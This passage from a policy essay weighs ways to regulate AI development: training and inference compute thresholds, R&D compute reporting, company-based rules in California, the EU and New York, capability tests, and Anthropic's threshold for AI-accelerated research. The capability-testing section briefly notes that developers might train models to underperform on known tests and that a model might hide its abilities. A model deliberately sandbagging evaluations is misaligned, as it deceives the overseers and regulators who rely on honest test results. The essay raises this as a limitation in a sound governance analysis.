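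Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the correlation is already too uncertain and changes too quickly to support fixed thresholds. In one of its examples, a version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion weights outperformed Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion, a year later. Comparing weights exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Llama's developers trained it on far more text. The Commission's rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10²³ for Llama. Falcon therefore had about 22 times as many weights but used only about five times as much compute. A fivefold drop in a year is still enough to make a threshold out of date quickly.

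Hooker recommends thresholds that move with the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would stop older designs from filling the regulator's list. But if it rises with the largest models, it will also exempt models that are as dangerous as before, merely because bigger ones exist. The EU's definition has the same weakness because it compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time instead of using a fixed level of danger.

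### Computing power spent on using a model

Training thresholds also leave out the computing power used to run a finished model. This has become a larger problem since Hooker raised it, because reasoning models do better when they write more, and agents can make many attempts at one task.

Suppose the model behind OpenAI's October mathematics release had 100 billion active weights and wrote 10 million tokens on each of the 4,000 problems it tried. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the project would have taken about 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. Even if these assumptions were wrong by a factor of ten, the total would still be well below the threshold. A user can get new mathematics, or a set of software exploits, with a tiny fraction of the computation used in training.

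Adding the computation used to run a model to its training total wouldn't solve the problem. A popular model that answers billions of harmless questions would reach any threshold, while a dangerous search with the same model might take one afternoon. It makes more sense to test a model with the tools and long runs that a determined user would give it. EU law leaves room for this. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

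### Reporting or limiting R&D compute

A rule on R&D compute would cover experiments directly. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations a year on experiments, the rule would apply to any developer that runs more than about 8,000 H100s on them around the clock. Developers would report the total and perhaps how much of it their AI agents control.

Outsiders can check part of such a report. Epoch estimated OpenAI's total from the size and electricity use of its data centres. But outsiders can't see how a company divides its chips among experiments, large training runs and customers. A developer could hide experiments by classifying them as customer service or by renting chips through other companies. To detect this, an inspector would need usage records from the developer and its cloud suppliers. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, points out that the Act's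 most demanding duties already depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use.

A limit on R&D compute would go further than reporting, but it would also restrict safety research and harmless experiments. By Greenblatt's formula for software progress, halving R&D compute would slow progress by about 27% if labour stayed the same, and AI assistance that raised labour by 76% would cancel the effect. A limit would also give developers a strong reason to choose better experiments, and it would do little to stop them from confirming an idea that needs only one small run. Reporting has fewer drawbacks and would be useful even if the relationship between experiments and progress is uncertain.

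### Rules for companies

Regulators could also make a whole company responsible for its research, whichever model comes out of it. This suits progress through many small experiments, because the same company runs both the experiments and the large training run that builds on them. It also covers internal use, which matters if AI agents do the research before any new model reaches the public.

California's law is only partly company-based. Its $500 million revenue test adds duties for companies that have already trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't cover a company that has only run small experiments. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require it. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are closer to a company-based rule.

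EU duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the market. Under the Commission's FAQ, some internal use also counts, such as use in processes essential to a product or service for others, but it's unclear whether using a model only to research its successor would count. A developer might keep such a model private and sell a smaller one distilled from it, without counting the larger model's training compute.

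Revenue is easy to verify from audited accounts, but it is a poor measure of research because a well-funded laboratory with no products may have very little revenue. New York's original law instead used spending on computing power, which tracks research more closely but is harder to audit. California counts affiliates together, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the rule by splitting into small parts. A company-based rule could still miss a small team with a very good idea.

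### Testing capabilities

Capability tests don't depend on how a developer made progress. A model that can take over a computer is dangerous whether it came from one insight or 37 million experiments. The EU AI Act already defines the most advanced models by their capabilities and uses compute only to presume that a model is one of them. The Commission can also act on warnings from a panel of independent scientists, which held its second regular meeting in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

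An outside evaluator with access to the model can verify a test result by repeating it. But a developer may use weaker tools in the official test than its own staff use, or train the model to do badly on known tests. The model might also hide its abilities, and tests miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

Capability thresholds are also harder to apply before training, when developers know how much compute they plan to use but can only guess at what the model will be able to do. California's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour compute over capability as the first test. The two work best together, with a compute threshold to select models for early testing and a power to designate others that turn out to be dangerous.

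### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic has also set a threshold for its research process, which is crossed when AI has doubled the company's rate of progress. This addresses automated research more directly than any of the laws, because it can be crossed without any unusually large training run. But it is the company's own commitment and applies only to Anthropic.

The result depends on which gains Anthropic attributes to AI, and Kwa notes that gains from additional computing power don't count. Kwa guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double, which matches Greenblatt's formula.

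This choice can determine whether a company crosses the threshold. On METR's central figures, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast, or 1.44 times under Tadepalli's split, and both are below the threshold. But if overall progress were three times as fast, which METR considered possible, crediting AI with 80% of the increase would give 2.6, above the threshold, while Tadepalli's split would give 1.88, still below it.

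A threshold that leaves out extra chips is reasonable for measuring how useful AI is, but less suitable as a warning of faster progress. If a company buys chips to test its agents' ideas, the threshold could miss much of the growth in attempts. A developer could also stay below the threshold by choosing a fast period as the baseline or by crediting more of the gain to new staff. To check the calculation, outsiders would need records of hiring, chips and experiments as well as benchmark scores.
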